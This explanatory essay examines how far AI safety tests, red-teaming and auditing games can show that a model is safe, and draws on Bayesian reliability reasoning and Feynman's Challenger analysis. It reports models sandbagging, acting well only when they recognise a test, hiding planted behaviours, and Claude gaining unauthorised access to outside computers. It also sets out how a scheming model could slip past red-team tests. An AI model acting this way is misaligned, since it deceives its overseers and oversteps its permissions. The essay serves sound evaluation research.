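
OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap between test results and behavior in use depends partly on how a model interprets the test. A model that handles a test like a puzzle may treat a warning as an obstacle to get past, and so look more dangerous in the test than it is in use. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in use. A developer could therefore use such a test to choose the safer of two models, but could not infer the failure rate in use from the score.

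A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security exercises. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. ITmedia reports that Anthropic thinks one cause may have been a tendency to explain away evidence against an initial belief. If so, Claude behaved worse because it believed it was in a test.

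These cases show that a model may recognise a test and behave differently without any plan to mislead anyone. Sandbagging, which means doing worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities, need not involve such a plan either. Anthropic gives two broad explanations for it. The model may be reluctant to behave dishonestly, which could affect its score if, for example, the test asks it to deceive someone. Or it may have a bad motive, such as wanting its developer to release it or watch it less closely. Researchers cannot tell which explanation applies from a low score alone.

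A model could still deceive its testers, and tests are least informative about the models that would be best at this. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist asked whether Anthropic's tests of Claude 4, reported in the model's system card, wouldn't have given the same results if the model were deceptive and misaligned. nostalgebraist doubted that Claude 4 Opus was such a model, but said that very little of this doubt came from evidence in the card.

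nostalgebraist is in effect asking whether the likelihood ratio for a clean result is close to 1. Suppose a test exposes 60 per cent of unsafe models that don't recognise it, but an unsafe model recognises it 80 per cent of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then detects only 12 per cent of unsafe models. If the probability that the model is unsafe was 50 per cent before the test, a clean result lowers it to 47 per cent, compared with 29 per cent if unsafe models never recognised the test. Kaur points out that a positive control would not reveal this. If the reference model doesn't recognise the test but the real one does, the measured detection rate will be too high.

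Adding more test prompts helps only if an unsafe model might recognise some of them as tests and not others. If an unsafe model has an 80 per cent chance of recognising the whole set and behaving well throughout, a clean result is at least 0.8 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a sound one. If the model had a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe before testing, clean results on any number of prompts from that set could not lower that probability below 44 per cent.

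Developers can try to make tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic has built scenarios from real internal records and included realistic computer systems. But OpenAI finds that more capable models are better at detecting inconsistent tool responses and invented data, so newer models may recognise a test that earlier ones did not. The same problem affects OpenAI's method of continuing real conversations, because models can recognise the test from its imitated tools.

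For this reason Anthropic says it will not base its safety argument on behavioural tests alone. Its models have since become better at acting without their overseers noticing. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic accepted in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card that this improvement weakened some of its claims, but judged that its conclusions had enough other support. thezvi mostly agreed, but worried that if each new card describes only what has changed since the last, small changes could add up until the original argument no longer holds.

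Real use is the only setting where a model would always be wrong to conclude that it is being tested. OpenAI monitors its models in real use, but some failures are so rare that seeing one would take a long time, and others are too dangerous to wait for. The monitors may also miss bad behaviour, and when a safeguard blocks an action, OpenAI learns less about what the model would have done without it.

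## What does red-teaming find, and what does it miss?

Most of the tests described so far use a fixed list of questions. A red team can change its approach after every answer and follow up odd replies that a fixed list would not cover. That freedom is the main reason to hire one, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, because what a red team finds depends on who was on it, what they could access and when they stopped.

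### From the threat to the report

Suppose an insurance company wants a red team to attack its new claims assistant, a language model that reads customers' letters and can pay small claims by itself.

Before a red-teaming exercise, someone has to choose which threat to test for. If the company chooses fraud, the team will try to get false claims paid, and it may never notice that the assistant quotes one customer's medical history to another. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for people planning an exercise, beginning with which version to test, which threat to test for, and why that threat comes before others. It covers six exercises, on early chatbots such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and 104 research papers. The survey is dated, but few later ones cover so many of the choices involved. Most of the exercises had broad aims, such as finding "harmful"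 behaviour. Of the papers, 69 dealt only with risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that almost everyone would call failures, such as leaking private information.

The company also decides which parts of the system the team can access. Testers who can only chat with the model will not discover that the payment system pays twice when the assistant repeats a request. CSET makes the same point about an app that exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine. It also suggests letting testers compare the model with a version that has no safeguards, to see what the safeguards contribute.

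What red-teaming finds also depends on who attacks the system and how long they spend. Feffer and colleagues found exercises that used chosen experts, crowds recruited online or at an event, and language models set to attack other models. Crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untested. Two of the six exercises lasted six or seven months before release. The automated attackers relied on a classifier to recognise offensive replies, and it had learned only the kinds of offence in existing collections. If the insurer hired a crowd for an afternoon, the crowd would probably elicit hundreds of rude replies and very few fraudulent payments.

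The team also needs to decide what counts as success, such as whether a promise to pay is enough or only an actual payment. Afterwards somebody has to write a report, make the fixes and check them. All six exercises found problems, and none led a developer to withhold the model. Fixes may have been enough to justify the releases, but the developers often published too little for an outsider to tell. Feffer and colleagues suspect that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be stopped, while an external team that would recommend it usually has no power to enforce it.

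### The model and the system around it

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most exercises start too late and examine too little. Red-teaming began as a way to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out, but AI companies mostly give their red teams systems that are already built. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to question seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to its retirement. At the insurer, the team would ask whether software should pay claims at all, and later whether staff had come to rely on the assistant too much to notice its mistakes.

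They argue this from the history of red-teaming and do not count how many exercises have the problem. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) systematically audits benchmarks, but not red-teaming exercises. It scores the benchmarks on eight dimensions, such as whether they reward a model for asking what an unclear request means, and concludes that their neglect of real deployment is structural. Red teams could still account for real deployment better than benchmarks do.

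The critique seems right about scope, but a review of plans can't replace attacks on the model. A review may reveal that the limit on automatic payments is too high, but it doesn't give developers a failure they can reproduce and test again after a fix. The insurer needs both, and it shouldn't describe an attack on the model alone as a test of its claims service.

### Why red teams are worth having

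Feffer and colleagues report that red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed in each of the six exercises they studied. They collected their cases from public reports, and an exercise that finds nothing is less likely to be reported, so these cases don't show how often red-teaming succeeds. Automated red teams can also find behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one such agent, used before the release of Claude 4, brought out a "spiritual bliss" state that the model's conversations tended to drift into.

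A reproduced failure is also firm evidence. If the insurer's red team gets a false claim paid, and a colleague repeats the steps with the same result, the assistant can fail in that way. This conclusion doesn't depend on the test resembling real use or on the team being skilled. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red-teaming as a type of "existence proof". The reproduced failure doesn't show how often customers will cause the same one.

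Red teams matter most where somebody will attack the system. Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. In one large competition in 2025, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems already in commercial use.

### When attack success rates can be compared

The insurer may compare the share of successful attacks before and after its fixes to find out whether they worked. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such a comparison. Both figures must estimate quantities worth comparing, and both must do so accurately.

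Published comparisons can fail the first condition badly. In one comparison that was later re-examined, a new attack succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests and an older one on 31 per cent, against the same model. But the new attack got 392 answers to each request and in effect succeeded if any of them was harmful, while the older attack got only one answer. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of 392 will be. The new attack may be better, but we can't tell from these figures.

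Chouldechova and colleagues then tried harmful requests, without any attack, on a model that had seemed relatively safe in another comparison. When they counted the best of 50 answers to each request, the requests succeeded 83 per cent of the time. The most successful published attack on that model had scored 88 per cent, though with a different judge.

The requests used in red-teaming may be a poor measure of harm. One published list of "harmful" requests includes a question about how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. The same list has ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly did.

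An imperfect judge can also make two equally safe systems look different. In one example, attacks on systems A and B both succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly. Suppose each system gives 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers. For A, the judge correctly flags 76 harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 46 per cent. For B, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 30, so the measured rate is 60 per cent.

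This could easily happen after a fix, because it may change how the model refuses. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook a kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. The insurer should therefore give the red team the same time and number of attempts for both versions, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions on each.

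### Planting faults to measure a red team

Software testers in the 1970s could directly estimate their detection rate through fault seeding. Someone planted bugs in a program without telling the testers where, then counted how many the testers found.

Suppose someone plants 50 bugs in a program and testers find 40 of them, or 80 per cent. The testers also find 24 natural bugs, meaning bugs that were not planted. If they find natural bugs at the same rate, the program had about 30 and six remain. But they would get the same results if natural bugs were harder to find and the program had more of them. If they catch only 30 per cent of natural bugs, the program had 80 and 56 remain.

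AI researchers also check their tests with positive controls, cases where the problem is known to be present. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) first ran its test on a published model known to be misaligned. The plan was to stop if fewer than 15 per cent of the model's answers registered as misaligned, and 24 per cent did. The paper also tested a model before any fine-tuning and found no misaligned answers in 400, which made it unlikely that the test was flagging everything.

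In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden fault into a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the model had learned to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that it did so. Three of four human teams discovered this, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without them failed. Like that team, an outside red team that can only send messages to a model has no access to the training data.

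Four teams and one model are too few to give a precise detection rate, and people cannot play again once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could repeat the game from the same starting point. A single agent solved it in 13 per cent of attempts, and many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings solved it in 42 per cent. These results may be too favourable because the researchers had used the same game while developing the agent. Another agent found seven of ten other planted behaviours, but a person had to read through the many suspicious conversations it collected.

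None of this measured false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute did, in a game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on some tests, and three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. In 160 person-hours, the investigators caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and accused all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. They had done better in a trial game in which the red team made only a token effort to fool them. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one team of investigators are not enough to establish a detection rate.

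For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeded if one was right. Using only ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

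Some tools made the agent worse. When it could read summaries from another automated auditor, its overall success rate fell to 30.9 per cent. It found a model that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a model that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to follow up suspicions taken from the summaries. The crowds that kept returning to easy harms had a similar problem, since they too were drawn towards one area and away from others.

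The table starts from a 50 per cent probability that the model has a planted behaviour and shows how that probability would change if this agent searched and found nothing, assuming that the agent never reports a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

| Models and tools | Detection rate | Probability of a hidden behaviour after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest group of models, average of all tools | 22.2% | 44% |
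| All models, chat only | 35.5% | 39% |
| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 30% |
| One group of models trained on documents, best tool | 86.6% | 12% |

The groups differ in how the researchers instilled the behaviour and how they trained the model to hide it. A developer would not know which row applies to a real model.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Sheshadri and colleagues think their planted behaviours may be too easy to find. They added each one through a short, narrow round of training, which changes a small, recognisable part of the model, while a natural fault may be more spread out. Their agent also knew that there was something to find, which an investigator of a real model wouldn't know. If she made ten guesses, at least nine would be false leads.

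Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. In the sandbagging game, the red team trained the models directly to do badly, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might reveal them in its written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues add that such a model might instead adapt to the investigators and be harder to catch.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted hidden biases for clinical tasks in models and had an AI agent look for them. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often the agent found it, with a correlation of 0.79. Researchers who happen to plant faults that models readily talk about will therefore measure a high detection rate, regardless of how good the investigation is.

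These games are most useful when the red team misses a planted fault, because the developer then has good reason to distrust its clean results for faults of that kind. Finding the fault shows only that the team can find others like it. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend planting many kinds of fault, because nobody knows which kinds best resemble the faults of future models.

### Can red-teaming show that a model is not scheming?

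A scheming model secretly works against its developers' aims and tries to defeat their safeguards. *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a developer who searches hard for inputs that make a model do something very bad, then examines the worst results to decide whether to release the model. Redwood Research accepts that this might catch a scheming model but doubts that it could show convincingly that a model is not scheming.

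Suppose a developer wants tests that block 95 per cent of scheming models but only 10 per cent of honest ones. An honest model must then be 18 times as likely to pass as a scheming one. If the probability of scheming was 20 per cent before the tests, passing would lower it to about 1.4 per cent. Redwood Research thinks red-teaming might make an honest model twice as likely to pass as a scheming one, but that ten times would be hard to reach. With honest models twice as likely to pass, passing would lower the probability only to 11 per cent.

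If a scheming model has even a 10 per cent chance of behaving perfectly throughout the tests, the factor cannot exceed 10 however many tests she runs, so she cannot reach 20.

Redwood Research describes two ways a dangerous model could pass its tests. The model could hold back whenever it suspects a test, as some models already seem able to do. Or it could misbehave so rarely that the tests miss it. The essay assumes that a developer can run about one test for every thousand inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 tests, the model then receives 10 million real inputs, and it does something catastrophic on one input in a million. The tests have about a 1 per cent chance of catching the behaviour, but it will occur about ten times in use. Misbehaving this rarely would not work for a model that gets only a few chances to do serious harm.

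Searching harder for bad behaviour may not help, because today's models are easy to confuse and a strong enough search will find it in an honest model too. If the developer finds nothing, she may not have searched hard enough. If she finds something mildly bad, it could be an ordinary mistake, and if she finds something terrible, the search may have pushed a harmless model into it. Because the results are so ambiguous, she could defend almost any decision to outsiders. She could also train the model on the worst examples and run the tests again.

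The argument assumes that a scheming model can work out such a strategy and follow it reliably. Redwood Research considers this fairly likely for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society. The sandbagging game partly supports this, because the models in it hid their abilities well enough to defeat the investigators. But people had trained them to do so, so the game is not evidence that a model would come up with the idea on its own.

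The starting probability also matters. A developer who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of scheming would only need evidence that halves her estimate to reach 1 per cent. She could reasonably accept weak evidence from red-teaming, as long as she had good grounds for the 2 per cent.

Redwood Research still recommends some red-teaming, partly because the weakest scheming models may be careless. But it thinks a responsible developer who is short of time should put three times as much effort into other ways of controlling the model as into red-teaming.

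Some recent work responds to the worry that tests are artificial. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Its scenarios then won 32.8 per cent of comparisons for realism, up from 4.6 per cent. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about that behaviour in those models. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) goes further by having the auditor continue real coding sessions for several turns. Neither method provides the level of evidence that Redwood Research asks for, and a model that misbehaves once in a million inputs would probably pass both.

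A developer could also calibrate its red team on models deliberately trained to scheme, but Redwood Research argues that the developer would have to be very confident that real schemers resemble the trained ones. The *AuditBench* results make that confidence hard to justify, because the detection rate varied greatly with the training method.

A developer may also be able to remove a hidden problem without detecting it. When Taylor and colleagues trained the sandbagging models on a single correct answer from the relevant test, all of them returned to full performance. Some honest models improved too, so the method could not reliably identify the sandbaggers. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to identify them, however. Taylor and colleagues caution that artificially planted sandbagging may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises naturally. The method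 also reveals only hidden abilities, and a scheming model could show all of its abilities in a test while concealing its aims.

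## When should a found and fixed failure lower confidence?

Fixing a failure removes one fault from the system, but the failure may be a sign that the development process let in others. In a simple case, a developer can calculate which of these should affect her confidence more.

### Judging the process by the number of faults

Suppose a sound development process leaves an average of 2 faults in a system, and an unsound one leaves an average of 20. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of many independent events that are each unlikely. An assessor thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the system she is assessing came from the sound process. Before testing, she expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 faults.

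Her test finds each fault with probability one half, and the developers perfectly fix every fault it finds. On average, the test will find 1 fault and miss 1 if the process was sound, or find 10 and miss 10 if it was unsound. With Poisson counts, the number missed does not depend on the number found once the process is known. So the number she finds is evidence about the remaining faults only because it is evidence about whether the process was sound.

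Suppose she finds 3 faults. The probability of finding exactly 3 is 6.13 per cent if the process was sound (e^−1 × 1³/3!) and 0.76 per cent if it was unsound (e^−10 × 10³/3!). Multiplying these by her prior probabilities gives 0.8 × 6.13 = 4.91 and 0.2 × 0.76 = 0.15. The probability that the process was unsound is therefore 0.15/(4.91 + 0.15), or about 3 per cent, and the expected number of remaining faults is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 10, or about 1.3.

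If she finds five faults instead, the same calculation gives a 75.5 per cent probability that the process was unsound and about 7.8 remaining faults. That is more faults than she expected before testing began, even though the developers have removed five.

| Faults found and fixed | Probability that the process was unsound | Faults expected to remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 1.0 |
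| 3 | 3.0% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 23.6% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 75.5% | 7.8 |
| 6 | 96.9% | 9.7 |

The fixes did not make the system worse. After finding five faults, she estimates that it originally had about 12.8, so she had been far too optimistic. Averaged over all possible results, testing and fixing still halves the expected number of remaining faults, to 2.8. She finds five or more faults about one time in five, nearly always because the process was unsound.

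Her estimate changes so abruptly because each extra fault she finds multiplies the odds of an unsound process by ten. Real processes come in more than two grades, so a real estimate would change more gradually. If she had known for certain that the process averaged 5.6 faults, she would have expected 2.8 to remain however many she had found.

Assessors in the nuclear industry have used a more elaborate version of this reasoning (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*). They use the failure records of similar systems to estimate how good the shared development process is, then predict the reliability of a new system from that estimate. According to Littlewood and colleagues, this is difficult because few assessors can put a probability on every possible quality of process, and because it is often hard to show that the older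 systems were similar enough.

### When the test is in doubt

Suppose a system is known to have exactly ten faults, perhaps because someone planted them, and the test has a detection rate of either 0.2 or 0.9. In this case, finding more faults should raise confidence, because fewer remain. If the test finds nine, its detection rate is almost certainly 0.9, so a second round would probably find the last fault. After two finds, a second round would on average find fewer than two of the remaining eight.

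Finding many faults lowered the first assessor's confidence because she knew how good her test was but was unsure about the system, whereas it raised confidence in the second case, where only the test was in doubt. Developers are usually unsure about both, so the same number of found faults can point to very different numbers of remaining ones. Five faults left the first assessor expecting 7.8 more. Had her test found each fault with probability 0.9, she would have expected only 0.2 more. Such a test would have found about 18 faults in a system from the unsound process, and five is much closer to the number it would find in a system from the sound process.

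If a tester thought detection rates of 0.5 and 0.9 equally likely before testing, finding five faults would leave her expecting about 2.7 more. That number would be hard to plan around because it averages a case where almost no faults remain with one where many do. She would do better to measure the detection rate on planted faults before interpreting the count. Because the count depends on the detection rate, a company that buys a better testing tool and finds more faults than last year should not conclude that its product has got worse.

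### Tracing a failure to an assumption

These calculations treat all faults alike, but the cause of one fault can be more informative than how many there are. Suppose a test gives the insurance company's claims assistant an invented claim, and the assistant sends a rejection letter to a real customer. The developer could switch off outgoing mail and record the problem as fixed.

The immediate cause was that the assistant used its mail tool. The assistant could reach a customer because somebody had built the test environment by copying the live system, including its mail connection. Everyone assumed that nothing in the test environment could reach the outside world, so the company monitored outgoing mail only from the live system, and no check caught the mistake.

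She then has to find out what else relies on that assumption. The payment tests run in the same environment, so the assistant may have paid invented claims with real money. Her colleagues also let it run unsupervised overnight because they thought it could do no harm there. Switching off the mail tool solves neither problem. Until somebody has checked every connection, she should not rely on the environment being isolated. If all the other connections are closed, she can recover most of her confidence.

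This kind of investigation can change the earlier estimate. Suppose that unchecked assumptions cause 5 per cent of the faults from a sound process and 50 per cent of those from an unsound one. After finding three faults, the assessor thought there was a 3 per cent chance that the process was unsound. If she investigates one of the three and traces it to an unchecked assumption, the probability rises to about 24 per cent, as it would if she had found a fourth fault. If she traces it to an ordinary slip, the probability falls to 1.6 per cent.

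She could keep asking why until the answer was the company's budget or its choice of chief executive. She can sensibly stop at a belief that she can check and that other parts of the system depend on.

The physicist Richard Feynman did this kind of tracing at NASA after a seal failed in one of the space shuttle Challenger's solid rocket boosters in 1986 and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, he asked whether the organisational weaknesses behind the accident were confined to the boosters or general at NASA. To find out, he examined the main engines, which had worked perfectly on that flight, and the electronics.

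He found that the safety rules for the engines had loosened in much the same way as those for the boosters. Cracks were discovered in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit for using them. But the last inspection to find no cracks had been at 1,100 seconds, so the cracks could have formed at any time in between. Aviation rules treated a cracked blade as a failure. Officials stopped doing so and counted only a completely broken one, which meant that no engine had failed by their definition.

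An independent group tested the shuttle's flight software as a customer would. When they found an error, the organisation treated it as very serious and studied its origin carefully to avoid similar mistakes. This had happened only about six times. Feynman thought the checking was of the highest quality, but he was less impressed by how NASA dealt with some of the sensors that fed the computers. Certain temperature sensors were still in use, and still failing, 18 months after engineers noticed the problem. His investigation gave good reason to lower confidence in the engines and those sensors, but much less reason to distrust the software.

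### Past success as evidence

Hot gas had eroded some of the booster seals on earlier flights, but the shuttles returned safely, and officials took those successes as evidence that it was safe to fly again. On one flight, a seal had eroded to a third of the depth at which one had failed in an experiment, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three".

Feynman thought NASA officials had misunderstood the term "safety factor." If a new bridge carries its expected load and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all. The shuttle's seals were not supposed to erode either. The erosion also varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, so it could be three times as deep next time.

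The flight record was also too short to be strong evidence. Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttles had completed 24 missions. The chance of 24 successes was 79 per cent if the engineers were right and almost 100 per cent if the managers were right. So the record could lower the odds in favour of the engineers' estimate by only about a fifth, while the erosion was strong evidence for that estimate.

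Feynman did give credit for repairs. The space shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Of the problems that engineers had probably solved, 13 had occurred in the first half of that time and only three in the second, so he took most of them for early difficulties of a new design. But some fixes might have missed the true cause, so he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. At 500 seconds per mission, that is about 1 chance in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the risk from problems that engineers had not yet solved.

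A clean record can support a prediction if it contains no such warnings and the prediction does not extend too far into the future. In *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems*, Rushby considers an airliner whose makers are already at least 90 per cent sure that it is free of faults. Few of the planes fly at first, so the makers only need confidence in about the first six months, which the flight tests can provide. A clean record over those six months then supports a prediction for the next six, when more planes are in service. If a problem appears, the airlines can ground the fleet while the makers fix it.

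The method works only if the record covers at least a tenth of the whole period, past and future. A record of exactly that length adds little. With a 90 per cent prior, it raises the lower bound on the probability of no failures in the rest of the period from 90 per cent to about 93 per cent.

### Returning to the decision that went wrong

A developer who finds the decision that led to a failure can sometimes go back and make a different one. Yoav Hollander, who spent decades verifying computer chips and driverless cars, recommends this to AI developers in Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026), where V&V stands for verification and validation. He wrote it in August in response to that summer's security incidents at OpenAI and other AI companies.

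Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. In what Hollander calls the "rewind-fix-check loop", they return to the last checkpoint they know to be good, try a better approach from there and test the result. They then put the model through the long reinforcement learning that may have caused the problem and test it again. If it fails, they may be able to fix it at that point, but Hollander regards this as an open question. Otherwise they have to make the fix in the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and repeat that training. In 2025, Anthropic similarly proposed rewinding a model's fine-tuning when it shows signs of misalignment.

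Rewinding to an earlier copy of the model and retraining from there takes more compute than training the finished model on a few corrected answers. But training on corrected answers may only suppress a failure, while the earlier copy never went through the training that caused it.

Hollander says that AI companies already find failures, retrain and test again. What he wants to add is a "coverage map", a list of combinations of circumstances that records how thoroughly developers have tested each one. For a driverless car, the circumstances might be the weather and the manoeuvre. His earlier post, *Coverage-Driven Alignment*, gives an example for AI models with invented figures:

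| Temptation | Role of the model | Share of planned tests completed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Chief executive | 23% | 0.5% |
| Self-preservation | Assistant | 100% | 1.1% |
| Reputation | Researcher | 95% | 5.2% |

If the developer looked only at the failure rates, she would worry least about the chief executive case, which she has tested least.

In Hollander's scheme, a new failure should usually lead to an addition to the map. For example, after OpenAI's agents were found to have used a hidden message board, he suggested adding the ways agents can communicate. He says the board went unnoticed for months because nobody had built a check that could have found it. He also wants the checking model to come from a different family than the model it checks, since related models may miss the same things.

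The missing check is also a problem for Hollander's own loop. A checkpoint is "known to be good" only according to the tests developers ran on it, so one with a failure that no test covered will still be marked as good. Hollander proposes testing more thoroughly throughout training, which makes the label more reliable but does not guarantee that it is correct. Rewinding also changes only the model. If the fault came from an impossible training task, the developer has to correct the task as well, or the model may learn the same bad habit again.

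Hollander recommends the loop by analogy with chips and cars, but he does not report an experiment in which it worked. He expects it to suit a model that is already mostly well behaved. He considers a model that would cheat on its tests a much harder problem, more like computer security.

### How much of the old evidence survives a fix

A fix changes the system, so the developer has to decide whether earlier tests still count. Some engineers would discard them all. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, criticise developers of driverless cars who drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. The name comes from aerospace. They accept that the practice can improve safety, especially if the system was carefully engineered and nearly perfect to begin with, and the fixes are too small to create new hazards.

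If a developer can dismiss every failure because someone has patched it or nobody could reproduce it, then no number of failures will ever count against her car. To argue credibly that the car is safe, she would have to find and fix the root cause of nearly all the failures and show that each diagnosis was right, which is especially difficult when the fix is to retrain a model. She would also have to show that few new kinds of failure remain. That is probably false if many kinds are each rare, as the faults in IBM's software were.

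Rerunning a simulation until the car passes is no better. Koopman and colleagues cite the "pesticide paradox", which holds that debugging a system this way removes only the bugs those tests can find. The system may still have other bugs that differ only slightly from them.

Koopman and colleagues argue that a developer who relies on road testing alone must start the testing over after every fix, because the fix may introduce a new fault. They allow the developer to keep some of the earlier evidence if she has a rigorous engineering analysis of the fix.

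Restarting the count of clean tests from zero after a fix can be too lenient, even though it sounds cautious, because it discards the failure along with the earlier clean tests. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) covers cases where developers have had to remove a fault in the middle of a test. Suppose a developer requires 1,000 clean tests. If she starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, 1,000 clean tests bring her average estimate of the failure rate down to 1 in 1,002. Now suppose the system fails on its tenth test, and she suspects that the fix did nothing. If she counts that failure, she needs another 1,992 clean tests to reach the same estimate, whereas a reset would require only 1,000.

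A reset can also be too strict. If the first failure comes on test 5,000 and the fix did no harm, her estimate is still about 1 in 2,500 even if the fix didn't work, but a reset would require another 1,000 tests.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has a similarly strict rule that experience from past use counts only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think one could reasonably call this too severe. Small changes can greatly reduce reliability, but they rarely do, so the old evidence is still relevant, though it is hard to say how relevant.

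Littlewood and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires the assessor to give a probability to every possible failure rate, which few people can justify. With conservative inference, she states only the few beliefs she can defend. The method then uses whichever set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs gives the worst prediction.

Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that the old version fails on no more than 1 request in 1,000, and 90 per cent sure that the new version is no worse than the old. Then there is at least an 89 per cent chance that both beliefs are true, in which case the new version also fails on no more than 1 request in 1,000. In the remaining 11 per cent of cases, nothing she has stated rules out a version that fails every time. So the new version's expected failure rate could be as high as 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.001, or about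 11 per cent.

This figure improves quickly as the new version passes tests, because a version that always failed would fail the first test. The table applies Littlewood and colleagues' formula to three levels of confidence in the fix.

| Clean tests of the new version | 50% sure it is no worse | 90% sure | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.51% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.13% | 0.104% | 0.100% |
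| 10,000 | 0.103% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

The old version's record is most useful when the new version has had few tests. If an assessor ignored the record and treated every failure rate as equally plausible, her average estimate after ten clean tests would be 8.3 per cent, compared with 0.51 per cent in the middle column. After 1,000 clean tests, both estimates would be 0.1 per cent.

The worst case never falls below 0.1 per cent, however many tests the new version passes, because the assessor has not ruled out that both versions fail exactly once in 1,000 requests. Littlewood and colleagues show that the worst case can fall below this limit if she has good reason to think that the old version may have no faults at all. With a 50 per cent chance of that and 90 per cent confidence in the new version, 10,000 clean tests bring the worst case down to 0.0037 per cent. But a developer who has just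 seen the old version fail cannot assume this, because she knows it had a fault. She would have to justify more detailed beliefs about the old version's failure rate, or argue for the new version directly.

The failure should also make her less sure about the old version in general. If her doubt that it met the 1 in 1,000 limit rises from 1 to 30 per cent, her worst-case doubt about the untested new version rises from 11 to 40 per cent, even though she is as confident in the fix as before.

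Confidence that a fix has not made a system less reliable also needs a basis. For ordinary bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50 per cent as a cautious figure, since programmers improve a program more often than they make it worse. Salako and colleagues would base this confidence on how often fixes to systems of similar complexity, approved in a similar way, have reduced reliability. A developer who retrains models could start such a record by running the same broad set of tests before and after every update.

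Even someone who is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one can easily become too optimistic. Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is not conservative to start with the same beliefs about the new version as about the old one and then update them with clean tests. In one of their examples, 100,000 clean tests justify a worst-case estimate of about 1 failure in 38,000 requests, but this method gives about 1 in 112,000. Using it means assuming that if the old version was bad, the new one is probably just as bad, so the tests would have exposed it. But the new version may have improved just enough to pass the tests.

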